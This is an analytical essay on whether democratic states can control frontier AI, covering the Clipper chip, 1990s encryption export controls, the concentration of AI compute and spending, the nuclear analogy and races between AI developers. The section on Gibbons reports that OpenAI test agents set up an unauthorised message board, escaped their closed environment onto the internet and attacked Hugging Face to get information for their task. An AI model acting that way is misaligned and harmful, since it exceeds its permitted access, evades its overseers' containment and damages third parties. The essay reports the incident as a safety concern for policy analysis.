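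In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. Manufacturers would put it in telephones to encrypt calls with a strong method that the NSA kept secret. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between the Treasury and the national standards institute, which would both release their halves to police with legal authority to listen. This arrangement is known as key escrow. Use of the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many devices that the rest of the market might follow.

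The government had developed the plan in secret, and most people first learned of it from a newspaper report. When officials later asked for comments, 318 of the 320 replies were negative. Privacy groups did not trust the government with the keys, and companies doubted that foreigners would buy telephones that American agencies could tap. The Department of Energy also objected. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the police access and keep the encryption. Manufacturers sold fewer than 8,000 devices beyond the 9,000 that the Justice Department had agreed to buy.

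The Clinton administration tried again, proposing that private companies hold the keys and offering looser export rules in return. By then the opposition had spread to Congress and the courts. A 1996 National Research Council study advised against any domestic ban on encryption and found that the public could debate the issue properly without classified information. A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, eventually sponsored a bill to relax the export rules.

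Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech, the same objection The Progressive had raised over its hydrogen bomb article. He won in the district court and on appeal, where Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that controls on encryption might affect the constitutional rights of everyone who could benefit from it. The law remained unsettled because Karn lost a similar case and the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

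The US government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. It moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, lifted controls on products with 56-bit keys in 1998, and announced in September 1999 that it would end nearly all limits on retail products. The final rules, issued in January 2000, also lifted controls on published source code. Restrictions remained on exports to sanctioned countries and foreign governments.

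### Why the government lost

*A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the deciding consideration was that key escrow would have held back the worldwide growth of the American technology industry. This is plausible, since the administration kept offering exporters concessions, but the concern about growth depended on foreign competition. By 1999 more than 500 companies in nearly 70 other countries were making or distributing encryption products, which were on average about as good as American ones. An export ban therefore cost American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone determined to have it.

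The government couldn't have stopped encryption from spreading by owning factories, as it had with plutonium, because an encryption method is mathematics that anyone can copy. Chips are harder to make, so the encryption dispute is weaker evidence of whether a state could control them. The government was also divided, since officials responsible for trade and for protecting American networks had reasons to want strong encryption even if the NSA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did not want it.

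The outcome was fairly good by the standard of democratic control. Citizens learned of the Clipper plan before it took hold, legislators and judges examined the rules, and the government reversed them. In practice, though, the reversal was incomplete. In 2015, fifteen years after the policy ended, researchers found that attackers could still force some browsers and websites to use the weak export-grade keys of the 1990s.

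### What the state kept

Private leadership in computing did not make any company a rival to the state. IBM made its money by selling computers, which the government could buy like any other customer, and the government kept its armed forces and courts. From 1996, federal law required the military to use commercial technology where possible. The state lost its exclusive position in computing, but its own capabilities kept growing.

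The state also gained new means of surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about Bullrun, a secret programme to defeat the encryption that people used online. Leung describes how the agency had quietly weakened commercial products after it failed to get key escrow adopted through public debate. Reuters reported that the agency had paid one security company $10 million to make a flawed component the default in its software. Under another programme, Prism, the agency obtained data from large internet companies. Voters could not object to any of this until the leak, whereas the dispute over key escrow had largely been open to them.

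Some telecommunications firms had given the agency unlimited access to undersea cables, while Yahoo reportedly joined Prism under the threat of a fine of $250,000 a day. After the leak, Apple, Google and others strengthened their encryption. This protected users, but voters again had no say in the decision. *NDSS Keynote*, from the organisation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, criticises the campaigners of the 1990s for being content to leave choices about fundamental rights to a handful of companies.

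It is disputed whether the victory of 1999 encouraged companies to collect so much data. One argument is that online commerce and huge corporate databases could not have grown without strong encryption. The cr.yp.to blog (2024) replies that the web of the late 1990s already ran on weak encryption, with 95 per cent of secure connections limited to short keys. If so, Kehl and colleagues also overstate how much the relaxed rules contributed to the internet economy, since Amazon and eBay both started while the controls were in force.

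The government and the companies clashed openly again in 2016, when a court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by a terrorist in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, saying that the software it would have to write would endanger all its customers. The FBI withdrew its request after finding another way into the phone, and the courts never settled whether the government could compel the company to help.

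## Who controls frontier AI today?

A few American companies control most of frontier AI, and governments own little of it. Different companies lead in making chips, owning data centres and building models, so none of them controls the whole chain. Competition is strongest in building models, where several developers, some of them Chinese, are within months of each other.

### From public to private machines

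In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. By March 2025 it was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI had equipped with 200,000 AI chips for about $7 billion. The largest known publicly owned machine, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, had 22 per cent of Colossus's performance.

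Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, traced this shift across 470 machines. They searched company announcements, existing rankings and the web for systems with AI chips on a single campus, and kept those with at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance at the time. They added up the machines' theoretical peak performance by type of owner. Companies' share rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 to about 15 per cent. The rest came from machines that had mixed owners, or that had a private owner but got over a quarter of their funding from a government.

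The sample covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Adding one machine can noticeably change the shares. Pilz and colleagues still consider the shift robust because it is so large. Governments also publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share is probably higher.

Public computing kept growing, but private computing grew faster. The leading public machines became 1.9 times as powerful each year, and the leading private ones 2.7 times. Similarly, government chip purchases kept rising in the 1960s while the government's share of the market fell. Governments can also rent time on private machines, but the owners decide whether to rent to them.

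### Spending beside the Manhattan Project and Apollo

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculate that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP) at its peak. NASA's spending peaked at about 0.8 per cent during the Apollo moon programme. AI investment in the United States has now reached the Apollo level. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026), of the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that investment in AI-related data centres, computers and networking equipment was about 0.8 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

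No official statistic separates spending on AI from spending on other computing. Epoch AI estimates it by extending the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers, attributing everything above that trend to AI, and adding data-centre construction and its own estimate for networking. Some of the spending above the trend may be on ordinary business computers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI higher, at 1.4 per cent of GDP, but this figure appears to cover all computing infrastructure, which already made up 0.7 per cent of GDP before the boom.

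Spending has grown since then. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, a PYMNTS review of company filings from November 2026, found that Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Meta and Oracle had spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. The entire Manhattan Project cost roughly $36 billion in today's money, according to TechRadar. The companies' total is worldwide and includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, compares this kind of total with US GDP and reports that analysts expect the ratio to double.

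| Spending counted | Period | Size relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Peak | 0.4% |
| NASA | Peak, during Apollo | 0.8% |
| AI data centres, computers and networking in the US | Early 2026 | 0.8% |
| All computing infrastructure in the US, including AI | Early 2026 | 1.5% |
| All capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 2025 | 1.4% |
| All capital spending by the largest cloud companies | Forecast for each year, 2027–2029 | 3% |

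The War Department hid its spending on the atomic bomb from most of Congress, whereas these companies publish their totals every quarter. But legislators do not vote on this spending; investors have the power to cut it, and some are nervous. PYMNTS calculates that the five companies spent $31.8 billion more in the quarter than their operations generated. It also cites a Bank of America survey in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months.

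### Chips, clouds and models

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips that the large cloud companies have bought, except at Google, which relies mainly on its own designs. Manufacturing depends on companies in other countries. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced processors, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70 per cent of the world's main type of memory chip, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Epoch AI notes that four or five customers have provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

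Most of the chips end up with the cloud companies, which run data centres and rent out computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Meta, unlike the other four, has no cloud business and uses its chips itself. Google alone had about 25 per cent, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent. These estimates are based on the peak performance of the leading chips sold in recent years, and exclude chips smuggled into China and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

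Meta owns about a tenth of the total, so the three largest owners together can have at most about 60 per cent. That is somewhat less than the two-thirds that *Governing Transformative AI* attributes to three companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the strongest models but own very few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore rents chips to a competitor of its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. In 2026 xAI, by then part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire first Colossus data centre to Anthropic.

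OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing infrastructure but own the models they produce with it, whereas DuPont did not own the plutonium it made at Hanford. A cloud company could seriously harm a developer by ending its contract, but it would not gain the right to the developer's model. Both developers are starting to acquire their own chips, which would make them less dependent on cloud companies.

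### How much compute the developers use

Because developers can rent chips, ownership is a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five American developers had for research, training and running their models at the end of 2025. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and converts other chips by their peak speed.

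| Developer | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Only OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its data centres over several years. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how the parent company divides its chips between its frontier laboratory and other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people.

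The central estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 per cent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and they used about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which came out in May 2026, before Epoch published these estimates, similarly concluded that the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI for other purposes such as biology, robotics and recommending content.

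### A projection for OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI works out what would happen if two companies began with 20 per cent and both rates continued. Each year their share would grow by a factor of 4/3, so after t years it would be:

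share = 0.2 × (4/3)^t

The companies would have 40 per cent after about 2.4 years and 84 per cent after five. The formula passes 100 per cent after 5.6 years, so one of the two growth rates has to change before then. Small differences in growth also change the result a lot. If the companies' compute grew by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of 4, they would have only 43 per cent after five years.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the share to rise faster. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he estimated that the two companies would take about 30 per cent of the compute added in 2026 and 40 to 50 per cent of that added in 2027. New chips do far more work per watt than old ones, so whoever gets the newest chips will soon have a large share of the total. Patel thinks the two companies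 could control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028.

These companies can outbid other customers because they earn more from the same chips. Patel puts the usual yearly cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt of data-centre power, and says that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. This advantage would shrink if prices rose, and Patel thinks the companies might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to buy 70 per cent of the world's new compute. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell that much compute when they have their own uses for it.

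Supply is another limit. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Factories cannot expand quickly. ASML's machines need special mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, and Patel doubts that the suppliers will build enough capacity to meet demand in the next few years.

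Governments could also slow the two companies down. Patel points to restrictions on new data centres in several American states, and argues that a developer prevented from selling its best model would have less money for chips. Voters and legislators can influence both kinds of restriction, even though they have no direct say in who gets the compute.

### Rivals a few months behind

Compute is more concentrated than capability. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, and in May 2026 the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 160, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, so no developer had a clear lead. Customers, including governments in a dispute with one company, could buy a similar model from another.

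Open-weight models reduce concentration further, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them without the developer's permission. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open models were four months behind the best closed models on average. The gap had been about three months in October 2025.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. The headline overstates this result, which covers only one kind of task. For a broader ranking of text models, Axios reports only that K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, suggested that the gap, previously six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

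Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier depend on the test. On cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). NDTV reports that the institute's estimate was six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months.

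*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Together, the estimates suggest a gap of three to ten months, with no clear trend.

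Chinese developers have come this close with much less compute. Patel estimates that most of the leading ones have 100 to 200 megawatts each, while Anthropic was heading for more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the six leading Chinese companies also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A large share of the world's compute therefore does not guarantee a large capability lead, although it may later if AI takes over more of the research.

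Even when a model's weights are published, its users still depend on cloud companies. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people who want to use it must rent chips or pay someone who has them. Patel says a small firm can already rent the hardware, download a Kimi model and sell access to it at a profit. Users can therefore choose between suppliers, but part of what they pay still goes to data centre owners.

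Open weights also weaken democratic control in one respect, because users can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall downloaded copies. A legislature could order a company to withdraw a closed model, but it has no comparable way to reverse the release of an open one. The developer also decides whether to publish the weights. Since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, people in democracies who want an alternative to domestic companies often depend on decisions made in China.

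### Models that stay inside the companies

These comparisons use only models that outsiders can test, but the leading developers have stronger ones. In August 2026, Patel said the best model had been trained in February and was still unavailable to the public. At the time, OpenAI was withholding a model called Astra from the public and from wide use by its own staff, and Anthropic had not released a model that its safety assessment called Model 2. OpenAI had released a version of Astra by November.

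Developers have both safety and competitive reasons to delay releasing a model. A developer that uses its best model for research while selling a weaker one can improve faster than its rivals. Patel thinks a company might keep its best model six months ahead of what it sells if progress accelerated. An open-weight model four months behind the released models would then be ten months behind the company's best model.

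Outsiders know little about this part of the lead, and the risk summaries that California requires for internal models go only to officials. Developers may also devote more compute to these models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Patel puts the research share at about 60 per cent for the leading developers and expects it to rise, because their executives and boards would rather build AGI than take the profit. If it does, more of the world's AI capacity would run models that only the developers' employees can use.

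## Can a state control AI as it controlled the atomic bomb?

A democratic state can slow frontier AI and influence where companies develop it, because they need chips, electricity and land. But it cannot keep control of the models as it did of the atomic bomb, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, private companies employ most of the experts, and the government is one customer among many.

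### The comparison, property by property

| Property | Atomic bomb in the 1940s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium from a few government plants | Advanced chips, mostly from factories in Taiwan and mostly in private hands |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own fissile material | Another copy of the weights costs almost nothing |
| Purpose | One kind of weapon | A general tool |
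| Customers | The US government | More than a billion users, governments among them |
| Visibility | Huge plants with a secret purpose | Huge data centres with a known purpose, running some models that outsiders cannot test |
| Employers of the experts | Government laboratories and their contractors | Private companies |

AI and the atomic bomb are most alike in that each depends on a scarce input. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals to control advanced chips as governments control fissile material, since chips are physical objects and come from very few suppliers. But chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would have more trouble finding a hidden stock. The US government also already owned the plants that made fissile material when Congress gave it a monopoly, whereas it owns few AI chips and would have to buy or seize the rest.

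Unlike plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years, AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. A government that controlled the supply of new chips would therefore gain more influence over the industry each year, even if it left the installed chips alone.

The greatest difference is that an AI model can be copied. Soviet spies stole the design of the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own plants. A spy who stole a model's weights would have the finished product. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, at one byte each, would fit on a single large hard drive. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likewise contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex plants, with models, which cost little to spread once someone releases them. A thief would still need many chips to run the model for many users, so controlling chips limits how widely people can use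 a copy.

The bomb had one purpose and one buyer, the government, which set the terms. Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has explained why the government is not the main customer of technology companies. In the 1960s, it stopped being the main customer of chip makers within a few years. A general tool like AI is also harder to restrict, because a rule aimed at weapons may affect hospitals and software firms too. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that policies modelled on nuclear control raise false hopes of stopping models from spreading and put too much emphasis on weapons.

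Outsiders can see a large data centre, as they could see Oak Ridge, but they can't tell from the building whether its chips are searching for software flaws or choosing advertisements. Baker, one of the researchers whose work Hatz reviews, thinks treaty inspectors could still verify compliance if they concentrated on the chips. Voters know much more about this industry than they did about the Manhattan Project. The petition by Szilard and his colleagues stayed classified until 1961, whereas in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly asked the government to build technical tools for slowing down automated AI development. La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* notes that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them.

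The state is weaker because these experts work for companies. Mint's columnist thinks no senior government official has shown a full or timely understanding of what the frontier laboratories are doing. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, say that these laboratories can change global security faster than states can write rules. A government could try to hire their staff, but Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, notes that classified work requires security clearances and that the industry relies heavily on people from many countries.

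### Gibbons on command, safety and the Manhattan Project

In her September 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons writes that the nuclear analogy draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority. Gibbons finds similar unease about AI. A former colleague of OpenAI head Sam Altman said that Altman was not the person who should have "his finger on the button". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for the government to have the power to stop the release of risky models.

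Gibbons thinks the analogy between a president and an AI executive fails because a president faces several checks and an AI executive almost none. The timing of the harm also differs, since a nuclear launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does harm later, when people misuse it. This delay leaves some time to reverse a bad decision if the developer can still withdraw the model.

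Gibbons's second subject is safety. She doubts that AI companies could meet the US military's standard for nuclear weapons, called surety, which requires the weapons to be "safe, secure, and under positive control". The companies earn money by spreading their products quickly and widely, although they have sometimes limited or delayed a release. Gibbons cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in a closed environment. The agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They then found a way onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task.

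Gibbons recommends stricter test environments, later public releases and tight limits on AI that improves itself. She also wants oversight of every developer, because she does not consider corporate goodwill a sound policy. State ownership would not be enough to ensure safety either. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* notes that nuclear technology was easier to regulate because states developed it, but that accidents still happened.

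In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons recalls that Einstein later considered signing the letter to Roosevelt his biggest regret, and she argues for giving the government more time to deal with the threats from AI. Talk of a new Manhattan Project works against this because it implies that an enemy is about to finish first, as Americans mistakenly believed Germany was.

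### What scholars take from nuclear history

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many of the writers reject copying any single institution, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ.

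The comparison with the atomic bomb gives researchers concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave. It also provides warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet espionage that developers should not put off safety work in the belief that secrecy will keep rivals far behind. Finally, the comparison makes bold proposals easier to discuss. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, but some researchers have revived the idea for AI.

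Hatz's selection of works probably favours the analogy. The review excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or engaged too little with a nuclear case, and people who think the comparison is useless have little reason to write a study that meets both criteria. The finding is therefore good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but weaker evidence that they are right to use it.

The part of Hatz's review most relevant to democratic control covers civilian nuclear power. Private companies own reactors under government licence, so this precedent is closer to today's AI industry than the bomb is. Some researchers would require AI developers, like reactor operators, to show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed limit. Hatz finds this group of studies fairly optimistic, though regulators would have to judge systems that even their developers do not fully understand.

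Control of the bomb was never complete. Foreign Affairs' *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* ("The Problem with the Analogy Between Nuclear Weapons and AI") argues that pressure from the superpowers and the cost of a bomb often did more than international institutions to stop its spread. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under American pressure, but India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built weapons, even though a bomb requires material that inspectors can trace. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) concludes that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international rules for it.

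### AI as electricity

Thompson compares AI to nuclear weapons to defend state power. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), he argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, companies cannot expect to control how governments use it, any more than a private maker of nuclear weapons could. Gruber (2026), who writes the blog Daring Fireball, sees this argument as a case against corporate rule, but quotes another journalist who calls it a case for fascism.

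The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the Pentagon is no better qualified than companies to look after superintelligence. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), he says AI resembles industrialisation more than a bomb. He says free societies regulated particular dangerous uses of what factories could make, rather than giving governments the right to take over the factories. This overstates how restrained governments were, since they directed private factories during the world wars. But most factories remained in private hands, and governments gave up most of that control in peacetime.

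Electricity is a simpler comparison. Every modern army depends on it, and a country without it could not build a tank. Governments own some power stations, such as the dams of the Tennessee Valley Authority, but they have not needed to own them all to keep their monopoly on force. They control the weapons and the armed forces, and buy electricity like other customers. Most military secrets concern the last stages of production, when engineers turn ordinary materials into a bomber or a missile.

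If AI is an input of this kind, the state can leave the general models to companies, add secret data, tools and plans in its own facilities, and protect only the result. The argument depends on how much someone has to add to a general model to make it dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that very little may already be enough in computer security, since the agents were not built as a weapon.

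AI could also replace the people who use force. A government's monopoly on force has always depended on soldiers, police and officials. A company that supplied AI to do their work would have a kind of influence that no power company has had, because electricity cannot arrest anyone, carry out an order or decide to disobey one. A state that seized a model could not easily tell from its weights whose orders the model would follow, whereas it could see whether a seized power station was running.

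The same change could remove a check on political leaders' power. An officer can refuse an unlawful order to launch nuclear weapons, but an obedient AI in the same job would not. The comparison with electricity therefore works fairly well for AI that helps people do their jobs, but poorly for AI that takes over the jobs on which the state's power depends.

### Different routes to the same control?

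Grogan argues that governments eventually take control of every technology that changes the balance of state power, though in different ways. Nuclear technology belonged to the state from the start. The internet became public, but the government runs separate classified networks. Private companies built the telephone system, and the state later required them to provide access for national security. Grogan expects the same to happen with AI, with a secret military branch developing apart from commercial products.

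Grogan includes encryption in this pattern, but it moved the other way, from the state into private hands. He says the government required copies of users' keys, but the Clipper chip was voluntary and failed.

The theory holds if it covers only what the state uses, which is roughly how Grogan words it. A government can always choose the encryption or the AI for its own army, but that is a much smaller power than control over the technology, because everyone else can still use the same technology. After losing the public dispute over encryption, the NSA regained some access by secretly weakening products. If the same happens with AI, the state may recover some control without voters knowing.

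Easy copying can help a government too. Grogan points out that an agency with its own copy of an open-weight model does not depend on a company's rules or finances, and no supplier can switch the model off. He exaggerates when he says such models have caught up with the frontier, since they remain several months behind, but they would still be good enough for much government work. The agency would have no monopoly, however, because its opponents could download the same model.

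### The levers a state holds

Restricting the supply of chips is the strongest means a state has of controlling AI. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on selling advanced chips to China. But the United States needs help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to control the whole supply. Grogan notes that limits on chips do not stop Chinese open-weight models from spreading abroad.

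Governments can also control AI through its need for electricity and land. This is slower, but voters can take part because local and state authorities can hold public hearings before they approve a data centre or a power line. La Nación reports that data centres are on course to use 6.5 per cent of American electricity, which gives residents their own reasons to pay attention. But refusing a permit blocks useful work as well as dangerous work, and the developer may build somewhere else.

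In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development until a federal agency has written rules. Offenders would face twenty years in prison and the dissolution of their company, penalties taken from the law on unauthorised nuclear weapons. Such a law could bind a company with offices and staff in the United States, but it could do little about a foreigner who had already downloaded a model.

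A government could also restrict the export of models, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that this would hurt allies. A model's ability to find software flaws is one reason to restrict it, but allies need that ability to defend their networks. The paper suggests that developers give priority access to allied security agencies and to the operators of essential services.

Government contracts give the state less leverage over AI developers than they did over the companies that worked on the bomb, because AI developers have many other customers. Grogan objects that the government decides who may enter the national security market, and that excluding a developer also affects the contractors who use its models. The Defense Production Act, an emergency law that lets the government direct private production, lets officials make a stronger threat. Judges can limit this kind of pressure,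 and War on the Rocks reports that courts found the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" unlawful.

No policy could let a government recall model weights that people have copied. It could, however, address its lack of experts and its limited knowledge of the models inside companies by hiring more specialists and requiring developers to give them access.

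## Is there an AI race of the wartime kind?

There are two AI races. Companies compete for customers and investors, and would do so even without a foreign enemy. The US government believes it is racing China, and its leaders describe the stakes much as wartime leaders did. It is unclear whether China is trying to reach the same goal. Competition put pressure on safety in 2026, though OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work to make it safer.

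### What the racers want

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the race between AI companies as a contest for market share and investors' money, and thinks Anthropic is winning. While preparing to go public, Anthropic estimated its potential market at $30 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the United States.

The companies also cite higher aims. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that a company that refuses to build it may leave it to authoritarian powers. He wanted Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

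The US government's goal is supremacy over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which abilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not win a war if factories, energy, engineers and allies still decide the outcome. If AI became strong enough to outweigh all of these, the United States might not be able to control it either.

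The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This complaint is about exclusion and doesn't show that Beijing wants to build superintelligence first.

### The American lead and China's aims

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. This roughly fits the estimated lag of three to ten months for open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, so China is a close competitor in models.

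The evidence about China's aims is more mixed. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, but some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, say they are trying to build AGI. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, finds it puzzling that a state so ready to suppress possible harms has not tried to slow AI research. Chinese leaders may think dangerous AI is far off, or they may fear falling behind more than losing control. In the first case, they would lose little by agreeing to slow down, but would not see it as urgent. In the second, an agreement would be hard to get.

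### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to show how a race can make every competitor less careful. There are n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

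score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake a stronger one by dropping its precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

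Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/µ. However, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

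s = µ/(en)

if µ is less than en. If µ is larger, cutting corners gains so little that every team chooses complete safety.

For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80 per cent.

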